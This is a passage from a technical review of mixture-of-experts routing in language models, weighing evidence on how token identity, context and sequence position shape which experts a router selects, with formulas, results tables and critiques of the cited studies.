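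The evidence that Mixtral was upcycled came from a social media post, and Xue and colleagues say only that the model was probably upcycled. Mixtral also has eight experts per layer, far fewer than DeepSeek-MoE, so the number of experts could also explain the difference. Muennighoff and colleagues found weaker vocabulary specialisation in Mixtral than in OLMoE, but their comparison has the same problem because OLMoE has 64 experts per layer. A convincing test would compare an upcycled model with a model trained from scratch that has the same number and size of experts.

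### Experts that collect words

Researchers had noticed experts that handle particular kinds of words before OpenMoE. *BASE Layers* (2021) introduced a model with 128 experts in a single layer and an algorithm that balances their load during training. In this model, the current token was "often highly indicative" of the chosen expert. For example, expert 42 received numbers, expert 125 received possessives such as "his", "its" and "their", and expert 72 received forms of "to be". These were selected examples, and for many other experts the choice depended on longer context and was harder to visualise.

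*ST-MoE* (2022) reported similar results for a model with an encoder, which reads a text with some passages removed, and a decoder, which writes the missing passages. Some encoder experts received mostly punctuation, verbs, proper names or numbers, but these examples too were picked from many experts with no clear pattern. The decoder experts showed no recognisable specialisation. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) traces such observations back to Shazeer's 2017 work on machine translation, which also examined an encoder. These findings may not carry over to the models in most recent routing research, which are decoders, because an encoder's attention can reach later words and a decoder's can't.

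Muennighoff and colleagues turned the observation into a measure. For an expert i and a token ID x, vocabulary specialisation is the share of x's occurrences that go to that expert:

V(i, x) = Nₓ,ᵢ / Nₓ

Nₓ is the number of times token x occurs, and Nₓ,ᵢ is the number of those occurrences for which expert i has the highest score. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer, so random routing would give a ratio Nₓ,ᵢ/Nₓ of about 1.6%. In layer 7, this ratio averaged about 90% for the most specialised expert, which received mostly characters outside the Latin alphabet, such as Cyrillic and Devanagari letters.

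Other experts in the same layer receive words on a common subject. Expert 37 received every occurrence in the sample of "Sunday", "Christmas" and "Olympic". Expert 7 received 98% of the occurrences of "Jesus" and 80% of those of "Holy". Expert 3 often receives family words, including 91% of the occurrences of "brother" and 70% of those of "wife". Muennighoff and colleagues connect these patterns to domains much as Xue and colleagues do. The router sends many tokens from books, which contain many family words, to expert 3. It sends tokens from scientific papers and code to expert 4, which often receives units and measurements such as "sq" and "GHz".

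A token needed only ten occurrences to count, so some of the 100% figures may rest on very few examples. The measure also covers only one expert at a time. If 40% of a token's occurrences go to one expert, the other 60% could all go to a second expert or be spread over the remaining 63, which would make the token's routing much less predictable.

Specialisation rises with depth in OLMoE, which contradicts Xue and colleagues' impression that layers behave alike. Muennighoff and colleagues also computed the measure with x as the next token the model predicts instead of the current token. In later layers, routing followed the predicted token more closely than the current one. This suggests that context affects routing, because "bank" leads to different predictions in sentences about rivers and loans. But the two measures overlap, because some tokens nearly determine what follows. An expert that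 receives such tokens will also appear to specialise in the tokens that follow them.

Experts also differ in their preference for predicted tokens. Expert 7, the religious one, has similar lists of current and predicted tokens, and both contain "Lord", "glory" and "Christ". Expert 3 is much more specific to current tokens. Its highest figure for a current token is 92% ("grandmother"), compared with 36% for a predicted token (the fragment "hood").

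### How much of the choice identity explains

Mutual information offers a single number for how far the token determines the expert. If E is the chosen expert and T is the token ID, the share of the uncertainty about E that T removes is

U = I(E; T) / H(E) = 1 − H(E | T) / H(E)

Suppose a layer uses eight experts equally often, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty about which expert is chosen. If each token goes to one expert 70% of the time and to two others 15% of the time each, knowing the token leaves about 1.2 bits. Token identity then accounts for (3 − 1.2)/3, or 60%, of the uncertainty. The remaining 40% comes from the context, including the token's position, because the same text always produces the same routing, apart from numerical noise.

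Tokens and contexts occur together, and everything the two share is counted towards the token in U, so the token doesn't necessarily cause 60% of the choice. If a router responded only to whether a text is code or prose, a symbol that occurs only in code would predict its choice perfectly, even though the router ignores the symbol itself. A router that reads context can therefore still have a high U, although a low U does show that context matters.

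Small samples inflate U, as they do mutual information in general, because a token that occurs only once appears to determine its expert completely. Minimum counts like those of Xue and Muennighoff reduce the problem, and a fairer test would predict the expert for occurrences left out of the estimate. When a layer selects several experts, the token may predict the first choice better than the whole set, or the reverse, so it also matters which of the two E stands for.

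*ST-MoE* gives the figures needed to do such a calculation for one class of tokens, the markers that show where a passage is missing. Its entropies appear to be in natural-log units, so an even spread over 32 experts would give 3.5. The markers' entropy in the encoder was 2.2 in the first of six MoE layers and 1.2 in the last. In the decoder it was 3.4 in every layer. Compared with an even spread, knowing that a token was a marker removed 37% of the uncertainty about its expert in the first encoder layer and 66% in the last, but only about 3% in the decoder.

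Load balancing may explain part of this contrast. Markers make up a larger share of the decoder's tokens, and *ST-MoE* balances tokens within groups, which were much smaller in the decoder. A very common token can't always go to the same expert if every expert must have an equal load. With 32 experts and one choice per token, each expert should receive about 3% of tokens, so if commas made up 5% of the text, they would have to be split between at least two experts.

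*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) directly calculated the normalised mutual information between tokens and experts. The values for the two kinds of router it compared differed by about 0.01. It also measured how much experts differ in the mix of tokens they receive, and the results were 0.808 and 0.805. In those models, changing how the router computes its scores barely altered how closely routing followed the token.

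Many versions of normalised mutual information divide by the average of the token and expert entropies, whereas U divides by the expert entropy alone. If tokens have 10 bits of entropy and experts have 3, a router whose choice is fully determined by the token scores 100% on U but only 3/6.5, or 46%, on those versions. Results from different studies are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

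### Models that route by token alone

If the token's identity is enough for routing, a model that routes on it alone should perform almost as well. *BASE Layers* suggested that the superficial signals it found might motivate simpler techniques. Three months later, in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) replaced the router with a lookup table that assigned every token in the vocabulary to one expert before training. The chosen expert still processed the hidden state, so context affected its output but not its selection.

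They compared this design with Google's Switch Transformer, in which a learned router sends each token to one expert. The table gives perplexity on validation text (lower is better).

| Training text | MoE layers × experts | Learned router (Switch) | Fixed by token (Hash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1 × 64 | 23.65 | 23.16 |
| Reddit | 1 × 128 | 23.52 | 22.89 |
| Reddit | 5 × 16 | 23.00 | 23.21 |
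| RoBERTa and CC100 | 1 × 64 | 27.41 | 26.99 |
| Wikipedia, 8,008-token vocabulary | 1 × 16 | 11.67 | 11.58 |
| Wikipedia, 267,739-token vocabulary | 1 × 16 | 31.76 | 32.32 |

Fixed routing won four of the six comparisons. It lost when the model had several MoE layers with few experts each and when the vocabulary was large. The large-vocabulary result is relevant to current models, whose vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens, but those models also train on far more text than the 100 million tokens of Wikipedia used here. In a separate test with a 4.5-billion-parameter model, fixed routing beat BASE throughout training.

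On the Reddit data, a random table gave a perplexity of 23.22, almost as good as the 23.16 from a table that balanced the load. Putting similar tokens in the same expert raised perplexity to 23.90, while spreading them over different experts gave 23.17. Roller and colleagues suggest that separate parameters help because similar tokens need the finest distinctions. If so, the neat word groups in learned routers may reflect linear routing more than an efficient division of labour.

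Routing by other information did worse. The previous token gave 24.16, and the previous and current tokens together gave 24.19. A separate model's prediction of the next token gave 25.02, and position alone gave 25.07, both slightly worse than the 24.90 of a dense model with no experts. Context could still be useful to a learned router, because looking up token pairs in a table creates a huge number of rare combinations, while a router with access to the hidden state can use context much more selectively.

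Roller and colleagues also gave Switch's learned router a separate embedding of the current token in place of the hidden state. With 64 experts, perplexity fell from 23.65 to 23.43, so removing context from the router's input helped slightly. A random table did even better, which suggests that a good assignment was hard to learn.

Instability during training may be one reason. *StableMoE* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a BASE model, 40.9% of tokens still changed expert after the first fifth of training, and 15.4% did so in the last fifth. Each change means an expert has learned from tokens it will no longer process. Xue and colleagues, by contrast, saw almost no change in the routing of "ed" and "an" between checkpoints, even after switching the training objective and reducing the share of code. The two findings are compatible because Dai and colleagues tracked individual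 occurrences, while Xue and colleagues plotted averages over all occurrences of a token, in which individual changes can cancel out.

StableMoE trains a normal router on the hidden state while training a second router to imitate it using only a 50-number embedding of the token. After 10% of training, the second router replaces the first and stays fixed. Perplexity was 19.28 with this method and 19.48 when the original router kept learning. The same method improved BASE's perplexity from 20.04 to 19.41. Hash Layers, which uses a fixed token table, scored 19.63, so a learned table did better than a fixed one here, unlike in the experiments of Roller and colleagues.

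The improvement could come from keeping the assignment stable, from removing context, or from both. Dai and colleagues partly separated these explanations by letting the second router use context through a small convolutional network or a Transformer. With the takeover at 25% of training, these versions scored between 19.38 and 19.65, against 19.34 for the token embedding. Context brought no benefit, but they suspect that imitating a choice among 32 experts provides too little information to train a more complex router. StableMoE also keeps some context in the layer, because the score that determines how strongly the selected expert contributes still comes from the hidden state.

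The resulting experts look much like those in models with ordinary routers. One receives adjectives such as "free" and "important", another pronouns, and another conjunctions. Since this router uses only token IDs, lists of the words most often sent to an expert can't establish that a router responds to grammar in the surrounding sentence.

Later designs with learned routers outperformed Hash Layers. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) reported that its model did substantially better than Hash Layers, Switch and GShard when each was trained on 100 billion tokens. All had about 2 billion parameters in total, but DeepSeekMoE used 0.3 billion per token and Hash Layers only 0.2 billion. DeepSeekMoE also divided its experts into smaller units and added shared ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving the router context.

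Fixed routing has nevertheless returned in one of the largest open-weight models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), both models in the series, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters, select experts in the first several layers using a predefined function of the token ID. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4* documentation describes this as a fixed mapping from vocabulary to experts, and the technical notes in *DeepSeek V4 Pro* list three such layers in the larger model. The later layers have learned routers.

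DeepSeek's previous model, V3, had ordinary dense layers in these positions, so the change added experts where there had been none instead of replacing learned routers. It may also avoid a training problem, because a fixed table doesn't have to be learned. Muennighoff and colleagues found that routing in OLMoE's first layer settled much more slowly than in other layers, and they note that the DeepSeekMoE team kept experts out of the first layer because its load was slow to balance.

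DeepSeek-V4's strong benchmark results show that a leading open model can choose experts without using context in its first few MoE layers. The results don't isolate the effect of this choice, because the attention mechanism, residual connections and optimiser changed as well. They also provide little evidence about the middle layers, where DeepSeek kept learned routing. Roller et al. and Dai et al. tested token-routed experts at different depths, and both got their worst results at the bottom of the network, but their models had few or no other MoE layers to compensate.

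All these designs test whether a model can work well when routing ignores context. A learned router may still use available context, even if the benefit is small, and the rest of a model trained with fixed routing can adapt to the restriction. Xue and colleagues proposed removing the trainable router after the start of training, which would directly apply their finding, but they didn't test its effect on OpenMoE.

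### Recovering text from expert selections

Nuriyev and Kulp reconstructed text from the expert selections of gpt-oss-20b, which is the most striking evidence of a link between tokens and routing. They were studying the privacy risk that someone who learns which experts are active, by running part of a model or measuring a chip's power use, could read a user's text.

Nuriyev and Kulp split web text into sequences of 32 tokens and recorded the four experts that each of the model's 24 layers selected for every token. A small network that decoded tokens one at a time recovered 63.1% of them, and its top five guesses included the correct token 80.3% of the time. They then trained a Transformer on 100 million tokens of text, giving it the selections for all 32 tokens in a sequence together. It recovered 91.2% of the tokens in new text.

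The second figure overstates how much each token's own selections reveal, because a sequence decoder can also use the regularities of language to fill gaps. If the selections indicate "New" and "City", it can guess that the token between them is "York". The sequences were also short, so at most 31 earlier tokens could influence the routing of any token. Longer documents would allow more variation in routing, and Nuriyev and Kulp did not systematically test how accuracy changes with length.

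Even perfect recovery of tokens from their routing would not show that the token determines the experts. Recovery requires H(T | R), the uncertainty about the token given the routing, to be small, whereas context-independent routing requires a small H(R | T), the uncertainty about the routing given the token. A token could be routed differently in different contexts and still be recoverable, as long as no other token produced the same routing patterns.

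The experts chosen across many layers can identify a token reliably even when the token only weakly predicts the choice in each layer. Suppose two tokens, A and B, are equally common and each layer has two experts. In every layer, A goes to expert 1 in 70% of contexts and B goes to expert 2 in 70% of contexts. Knowing the token reduces the uncertainty about one layer's choice from 1 bit to 0.88 bits, so token identity accounts for only 12% of that uncertainty. But if the choices in different layers are independent given the token, a majority vote over 24 layers identifies the token about 98% of the time.

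The same principle applies to real models, although their layers are not independent and their vocabularies are much larger. The 63.1% figure combines evidence from 96 expert selections, each of which may depend only weakly on the token.

The estimate of 206 bits of routing entropy per token also doesn't show how far token identity determines the chosen experts. It adds up the layers' entropies without subtracting the information they share, so even routing determined entirely by the token could reach 206 bits if the layers averaged 8.6 bits each.

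## The same token in different contexts

The most direct test of context-independent routing puts the same token into different texts and compares the experts selected for it. If the router uses only the token ID, the expert overlap is 100%. A lower figure means that the surrounding text changed the choice. To find out whether meaning is responsible, an experimenter needs to compare pairs of texts in which a word keeps its sense, such as "bank" in two sentences about rivers, with pairs in which the sense changes, such as "bank" in one sentence about rivers and one about loans. If the overlap is higher when the sense stays the same, the router responds to the sense or to something that accompanies it, such as the vocabulary and subject that two sentences about rivers share.

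The complementary test keeps the surrounding text fixed and replaces the token, once with a synonym and once with a word that means something else. If the router assigned experts to token IDs arbitrarily, as the random tables of Roller and colleagues do, a synonym would share no more experts with the original than any other word. More overlap for synonyms means that routing partly follows meaning. This overlap could occur even if the router didn't use context, because synonyms tend to have similar embeddings, and a router that received only the embedding would give them similar scores. Evidence about context must therefore come mainly from the test that keeps the token fixed and changes the text around it.

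### Words that keep or change their sense

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, ran both tests on six models.

| Model | Parameters | Routed experts per layer (N) | Selected per token (k) | Overlap expected by chance (k/N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 256 | 8 | 3.1% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 400 billion | 128 | 1 | 0.8% |
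| Mixtral 8x22B | 141 billion | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 109 billion | 16 | 1 | 6.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16 billion | 64 | 6 | 9.4% |

The fixed-token test used 1,000 pairs of sentences from Words-in-Context, a dataset in which a word has either the same sense in both sentences or two different senses. "Carry", for example, has different senses when someone carries camping gear and when sound carries over water. The prompt asked the model to define the word in its context and then supplied the beginning of an answer, which ended with the word. A decoder can't use later words, so this repetition ensures that it has processed "camping gear" before it reaches "carry" again.

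To compare models with different numbers of experts, they corrected the overlap for chance. If two occurrences share o of their k experts, the score is

(o/k − k/N) / (1 − k/N)

The chance-corrected overlap between two selections of experts is 1 when they are identical and averages 0 when they are random. Sharing six of eight experts in DeepSeek-R1 gives 0.74, while sharing one of two in Mixtral gives 0.33.

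In all six models, the overlap averaged over layers was higher when the word kept its sense (p < 0.001), but the difference was at most about 0.06. Even when the sense changed, overlap stayed far above chance, at roughly 0.7 or higher in the Mixtral models and 0.4 or higher in the DeepSeek models. Token identity therefore had a much larger effect than word sense. The prompts exaggerate the effect of token identity somewhat, because the words immediately before the target were always the same.

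The difference was largest in the middle layers, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. The Llama results were noisier, as expected, because each token has only one routed expert, so a pair either matches completely or not at all. Larger models generally showed larger differences, though Llama-4-Scout's was large for its size. Six models from three developers are too few to separate the effect of size from those of expert count and training.

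The experiment shows that context affects routing, but it's weaker evidence that word sense is the cause. Pairs in which the sense changes probably also differ more in subject and vocabulary than pairs in which it stays the same. Asking for a definition makes the sense unusually important to the model's next words, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary text.

For the fixed-text test, Olson and colleagues used SWORDS, a dataset of word substitutions. In one sentence, "glorious" describes a show and is replaced with either "splendid", which is close in meaning, or "notable", which isn't. In all six models, the original word shared more experts with the close replacement than with the distant one (p < 0.0001). Similar embeddings could produce this result even if context had no effect. Comparing the same three words in unrelated sentences would show how much of the difference comes from the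 words alone.

### "Wait" and related words in DeepSeek-R1

Olson and colleagues also looked for experts associated with a style of reasoning. They ran DeepSeek-R1 on Reactor Lab, a simulated science task in which an agent tunes crystals to start a reactor. They collected 200,000 hidden states from layer 7, just before the router, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 28,672 features on them.

The feature most active on "Wait" was also active on "bet", "probably" and "attempt", which they interpret as a pattern of uncertainty and double-checking. For each of ten tokens on which this feature was active, they listed the five experts selected most often. Experts 133 and 136 each appeared in eight of the ten lists, and experts 81, 89 and 138 each appeared in at least half. They conclude that experts also specialise by "thought process".

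Their other lists weaken this conclusion. Expert 136 is in all ten lists for a feature found through the token "UUID", a software identifier, so it may simply be chosen often in this task. Experts 81 and 89 are in every list for a feature linked to "hypothesis". The tokens that activate the "Wait" feature also include "3", "It" and "notes", which have no obvious connection to doubt. The lists for "Wait" and "wait" share only expert 133, although the words differ only in capitalization.

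The autoencoder may also have overfitted its small dataset, since it made more than 600 passes over the 200,000 states during training. Each list combines all occurrences of a token, so the lists can't show whether the same token goes to different experts in different contexts. Olson and colleagues also suggest that experts control high-level reasoning, but they didn't alter the feature or the experts to test this.

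### "Apple" and "bank"

Wang and colleagues put the token "apple" into an everyday text and a text about coding, and plotted the experts selected for it in each layer of gpt-oss-20b. The two selections overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. They also put a six-token sentence into an everyday and a medical setting, compared how often its tokens used each expert, and got a similar result. They expected this pattern because the first layers are closest to the embedding, and attention has mixed in more context by the later layers.

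These two examples are charts, without overlap figures or a comparison between two everyday texts. They illustrate that a current model can send the same token to different experts, but they aren't enough to establish how often this happens or which difference between the texts matters. Ye and colleagues likewise report that a colon is routed along different expert paths depending on its role.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports that 86% of the experts selected for "bank" differed between "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The paper's model selects experts in three rounds within each layer, choosing four of 1,024 experts each round and then updating the token's state.

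The 86% is based on Jaccard similarity, the number of experts the two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. In the first two rounds, the two sets of four shared one expert and contained seven different experts, which gives 1/7, or 14.3%. In the third, they shared two experts, which gives 2/6, or 33.3%. By the definition of expert overlap used for the other models, the two occurrences of "bank" shared 25%, 25% and 50% of their experts, against about 0.4% by chance. Context changed most of the selection, but the overlap was still far above chance.

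Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that routing is "genuinely semantic". One pair of phrases can't establish this, because the word before "bank" changed along with the meaning of "bank". Comparing "central bank" with "commercial bank" would help separate the effect of the preceding word from that of meaning.

The model is also unusual. It has 76 to 84 million parameters, was trained only on Wikipedia text, and has experts that each read one direction of the hidden state and write one direction back. The router reduces the state to 64 numbers and ranks experts by the cosine similarity between this vector and a learned vector for each expert. Using cosine similarity makes little difference to the ranking, since dividing by the length of the token's vector scales all the scores equally. But with 1,024 very small experts, even a modest change in the state may replace several of the chosen ones.

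### One token across many generated texts

Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, compared far more occurrences. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which selects eight of 256 experts per layer, write 851 C programs from a single prompt about sorting numbers. They then compared the experts selected at corresponding positions in the programs. Two random selections would have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.016.

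When the same token appeared in two different programs, the similarity was 0.71 in the first layer, which corresponds to sharing between six and seven of eight experts. At layer 20 it was 0.44, or about five of eight. The average over all layers was 0.48. Even among programs that compiled to identical machine instructions, with almost all their differences in comments and blank lines, the average was only 0.65. Small routing margins probably account for some of these changes.

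They also followed 20 pairs of programs that were identical up to a certain token and then diverged. Positions with the same token had a similarity of 0.58 shortly after the split and 0.29 after 200 more tokens. This drop would be expected if the growing difference in context mattered, but the share of positions with matching tokens also fell, from 20% to 2%, so the later figure may reflect a different mix of tokens.

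Positions with different tokens had an average similarity of 0.175, about 11 times the 0.016 expected from random selection. Hayashi and colleagues attribute this to the shared context, but part of it must come from uneven use of the experts. At layer 14, one expert was among the eight selected at 67% of positions. Two positions chosen at random would therefore both use it about 45% of the time, which alone nearly doubles the expected similarity. A comparison with unrelated texts would give a better baseline.

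In a related experiment, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept the model's output token fixed (*Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*). They recorded a Qwen3 model's routing just before it ended its answers to ten mathematics problems. When they matched each answer to those with the most similar routing, fewer than 5% of the matches came from a different problem. In gpt-oss, at the marker that opens the final answer, fewer than 1% of the matches came from a different reasoning-effort setting.

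The recorded routing comes from the step that predicts the token, when the router is processing the previous token. That previous token may differ between answers, so this is a weaker test of whether an input token determines its experts. The comparison also combines all layers, so small differences in each layer could add up, as they do when text is recovered from routing.

### Why OpenMoE's results looked different

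Wang and colleagues believe that OpenMoE's routing appeared context-independent because the model hadn't had enough training. They didn't test this, and neither did the other studies described here. A direct test would repeat the fixed-token comparison on successive checkpoints of one model.

The indirect evidence mostly goes against their explanation. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained their model on only 1.64 billion tokens, compared with hundreds of billions for OpenMoE, and most of the experts chosen for "bank" still changed with context. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* ranked experts by how much they contributed to processing each kind of text and found that the rankings changed little between successive checkpoints, with median correlations of 0.92 for OpenMoE and 0.99 for OLMoE. It also found neurons specific to certain domains after just 20 billion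 tokens. These measurements are for kinds of text, not single tokens, so they don't rule out that context dependence grows slowly.

Hayashi and colleagues instead point to the choice of layer. Their measurements and the "apple" example show that the token's influence varies between layers in newer models. But Xue and colleagues mainly plotted the third of four MoE layers, well past the early layers where token identity has the most influence. If OpenMoE behaved like Qwen3.5, routing in that layer should have depended considerably on context. The choice of layer is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

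Olson and colleagues raise a third possibility, that earlier models had too few experts for fine distinctions. Their results count against a strict version of this idea, because word sense affected routing in Mixtral and Llama-4-Scout, which have eight and 16 experts per layer, fewer than OpenMoE's 32. More experts could still strengthen the effect, but testing that would require models that differ only in the number of experts.

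Averaging over contexts is the best-supported explanation. Suppose a router always sends "bank" to expert 1 in financial text and to expert 2 in text about rivers, and 90% of the word's occurrences are financial. Context completely determines the choice, yet a plot of all occurrences shows 90% going to expert 1, which looks like strong specialisation by token. Hayashi and colleagues criticise OpenMoE for averaging over contexts in this way.

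None of these studies measured how much OpenMoE's routing depends on context in ways the averages don't show. Its checkpoints are available, so a researcher could compare the experts chosen for "ed" in different sentences. In Qwen3.5, at least, the two findings are compatible, because the token strongly influenced the selection and the context changed a large part of it.

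## Position in the sequence and repetition between neighbouring tokens

A router receives only a token's hidden state, with no separate input for position. In models such as OLMoE and OpenMoE, the embedding that starts the residual stream is the same wherever the token appears, so position can affect routing only if attention first adds positional information to the stream.

### How position reaches the router

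Attention computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can attend to. The dot product of the two determines how much weight that token gets. OLMoE and OpenMoE use rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys before this comparison. They divide each vector into pairs of entries and turn each pair through an angle proportional to the token's position, mθ for a query at position m and nθ for a key at position n. If both pairs were (1, 0) before the rotation, they contribute

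cos((m − n)θ)

to the dot product. Only the distance m − n matters, so tokens 110 and 107 compare in the same way as tokens 10 and 7. Each pair has its own θ. Pairs with a large θ respond to small differences in distance, and pairs with a small θ respond only to large ones.

The causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, can add information about a token's distance from the start of the text to its representation. Suppose attention weights all available tokens equally, and only the first token contributes a component along some direction, with size 1. At position n, the attention output then has a component of 1/n along that direction. This component falls by 0.5 between the first and second positions, but by only 0.000015 between the 255th and 256th. A router that responded to this direction could tell early tokens from late ones but could hardly distinguish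 two neighbouring late tokens. Real attention weights are uneven, and rotary encodings can make the weight on the first token depend on its distance, which gives a second clue to absolute position.

Attention comes before the router in every layer, so even the first router can receive this information. But the information does not affect that router's choice if it lies in the router-blind part.

### Routing averaged by position

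Xue and colleagues looked for position effects in OpenMoE by plotting the share of tokens that each expert received at each position. Some experts received more tokens at certain positions, and tokens at neighbouring positions tended to go to similar experts, such as experts 10 and 19 in one plot. The plots come from the third MoE layer, which follows at least a dozen attention layers that could have added information about position.

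Position separated the experts less than token ID did, judging by the standard deviation of the experts' shares. Sampling noise may exaggerate this difference. If a router sent 129 occurrences of a token to two of 32 experts at random, each expert would receive 6.25% of them on average, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. But noise can't explain how unevenly very common tokens were distributed among experts, so token ID probably does separate the experts more than position. Part of the position effect may come from vocabulary, because documents often open with a title or header.

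If a model limits how many tokens each expert can process, a token's position can also change which experts process it, even if the router ignores position. OpenMoE has this limit and drops any token sent to a full expert, so later tokens were more likely to be dropped. On ordinary training text the model dropped few tokens even after position 1,500, but on multilingual text and instructions it dropped a large share of the later ones. Fine-tuning on instructions made little difference. Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE have no such limit, but the same pattern appeared when Xue and colleagues imposed one.

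Ternovtsii and Bilak's "bank" example shows that position alone doesn't determine which experts the router chooses, because "bank" is the third word in both "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" but is routed differently. The example doesn't show whether position has any effect, so it doesn't establish their claim that routing is "not positional". Testing for an effect would require moving the same phrase to a different place in a text.

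### What a classifier can read in OLMoE's first layer

Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025), in *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers*, tested whether a token's position is available to a router. They ran 256-token sequences through the first layer of OLMoE and collected the normalised hidden states just before the router. They then trained a logistic regression on these states to predict each token's position at several levels of detail. Logistic regression has the same form as the router, since both apply a linear map followed by a softmax.

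| Prediction | Classes | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even position | 2 | 49.9% | 50% |
| Half of the sequence | 2 | 91.7% | 50% |
| Quarter of the sequence | 4 | 75.9% | 25% |
| Block of 16 tokens | 16 | 41.8% | 6.3% |
| Block of 2 tokens | 128 | 6.8% | 0.8% |
| Exact position | 256 | 3.6% | 0.4% |

The hidden state clearly contains approximate position. Accuracy for exact position is low, at 3.6%, but that is nine times chance. A classifier could reach about that accuracy by correctly identifying only the first nine positions. We would expect this kind of result from the 1/n example.

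Bershatsky and Oseledets attribute the failure to distinguish odd from even positions to the rotary encodings, and suggest that the slowly rotating pairs matter more than the fast ones. They didn't test this explanation. The causal mask could produce the same pattern, since a signal that changes smoothly across the text contains almost no information about whether a position is odd or even.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that position "plays a crucial role in routing decisions". The experiment doesn't support this, because the classifier was trained to find position, whereas OLMoE's router learned its weights for other purposes. At most 63 of the 2,048 directions in the state can affect which experts that router selects, but the classifier could use all 2,048. A better test would be to train the classifier on the router-visible part alone, or to remove the position signal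 from the state and check whether the selected experts change. Position might matter in the first layer but not in later ones, since it is nearly absent from the router-visible part in middle layers.

Bershatsky and Oseledets also propose static routing, in which a token's position determines its experts. The results of Roller and colleagues give little reason to expect this to work well, because their model with position-based routing did slightly worse than a model with no experts.

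### Repetition from one token to the next

Two neighbouring tokens have almost the same position and preceding text, but usually different IDs. How often they share experts therefore indicates how much routing depends on things other than the token's ID. Jiang and colleagues measured this in Mixtral, which selects two of eight experts per token.

The chance levels are 12.5% for the same first choice and 46.4% for sharing at least one of the two experts. The second figure is 1 − 15/28, because 15 of the 28 possible pairs include neither of the current token's experts.

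| Text | Same first choice, layer 0 | Layer 15 | Layer 31 | At least one expert shared, layer 0 | Layer 15 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 14.0% | 27.9% | 22.7% | 46.5% | 62.3% | 52.9% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 14.1% | 28.4% | 19.7% | 44.9% | 67.0% | 44.5% |
| GitHub code | 14.9% | 28.1% | 19.7% | 49.9% | 66.9% | 49.2% |
| Books | 13.9% | 26.1% | 26.3% | 49.5% | 63.1% | 52.2% |
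| Philosophy papers | 13.6% | 25.3% | 22.1% | 46.9% | 61.9% | 51.3% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 14.2% | 24.6% | 22.0% | 48.6% | 61.6% | 51.8% |
| Stack Exchange | 13.6% | 27.2% | 23.6% | 48.2% | 64.6% | 53.6% |
| English Wikipedia | 14.4% | 23.6% | 25.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| Chance | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 46.4% |

In Mixtral's first layer, neighbouring tokens repeat experts barely more often than chance predicts. At layer 15, they have the same first choice about twice as often as chance predicts. Repetition in the last layer is generally between these levels, but on synthetic mathematics neighbours share an expert slightly less often than chance predicts. The kind of text affects repetition much less than the layer does, which fits the model's lack of obvious topic experts.

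Uneven use of the experts raises these chance levels, but it would have to be extreme to explain the repetition in the middle layer. For example, two unrelated tokens would have the same first choice 25% of the time if first choices were split evenly among only four of the eight experts.

Bershatsky and Oseledets extended the comparison beyond pairs of tokens. They divided text into blocks of n tokens and counted an expert as active in a block if the router selected it for at least one token there. They then measured the average length of unbroken runs of active blocks, which they call the correlation length. In OLMoE, the correlation length was longer than it was for random selections and peaked in the middle layers, in line with the Mixtral results.

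They also fitted a curve to show how the correlation length ξ grows with block size:

ξ = ξ₀e^(αn)

If the router selects an expert at random for one token in eight, the expert is absent from a block of n tokens with probability (7/8)ⁿ, so the average run of blocks that use it is (8/7)ⁿ blocks long. This gives α = ln(8/7), or 0.134, close to the 0.131 fitted to random data. In OLMoE, each expert also processes one token in eight on average, but α was only 0.074. This suggests that an expert's uses are clustered, with longer gaps between clusters than random selection would leave. The fits need some caution, because the random data for one expert in 16 also gave 0.131, where the same calculation predicts 0.065.

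A router that responded only to topic would also produce long runs, so these runs don't show that routers use position, although Bershatsky and Oseledets include them in their evidence for it.

### Local routing consistency in newer models

Repetition is useful because a device with little memory can keep recently used experts in fast storage and leave the rest on disk. In *Not All Models Suit Expert Offloading*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore measured this repetition, which they call local routing consistency, in 20 models on 22,528 texts of 512 tokens each.

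Their main measure replaces the router's choices with a fixed group of experts for each segment of m tokens. It then asks how closely the best such groups could match the real choices, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the selections that the group covers, FN counts those it misses, and FP counts the cases where the group includes an expert that the token didn't use. Suppose a router selects an expert for 12 tokens in one 16-token segment and for two in another. Including the expert in only the first segment gives TP = 12, FP = 4 and FN = 2, for a score of 80%. If the same 14 selections were split evenly between the segments, the best possible score would be 61%.

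Liang and colleagues don't correct this score for chance, and a router that selects a larger share of its experts gets a higher score even if it chooses at random. The last column of the table shows the score for random, even selections under their definition.

| Model | Share of experts selected per token (k/N) | Score for 16-token segments | Score expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1/16 | 54% | 24% |
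| OLMoE | 1/8 | 51% | 32% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1/4 | 49% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3/32 | 38% | 28% |
| OpenMoE | 1/16 | 29% | 24% |

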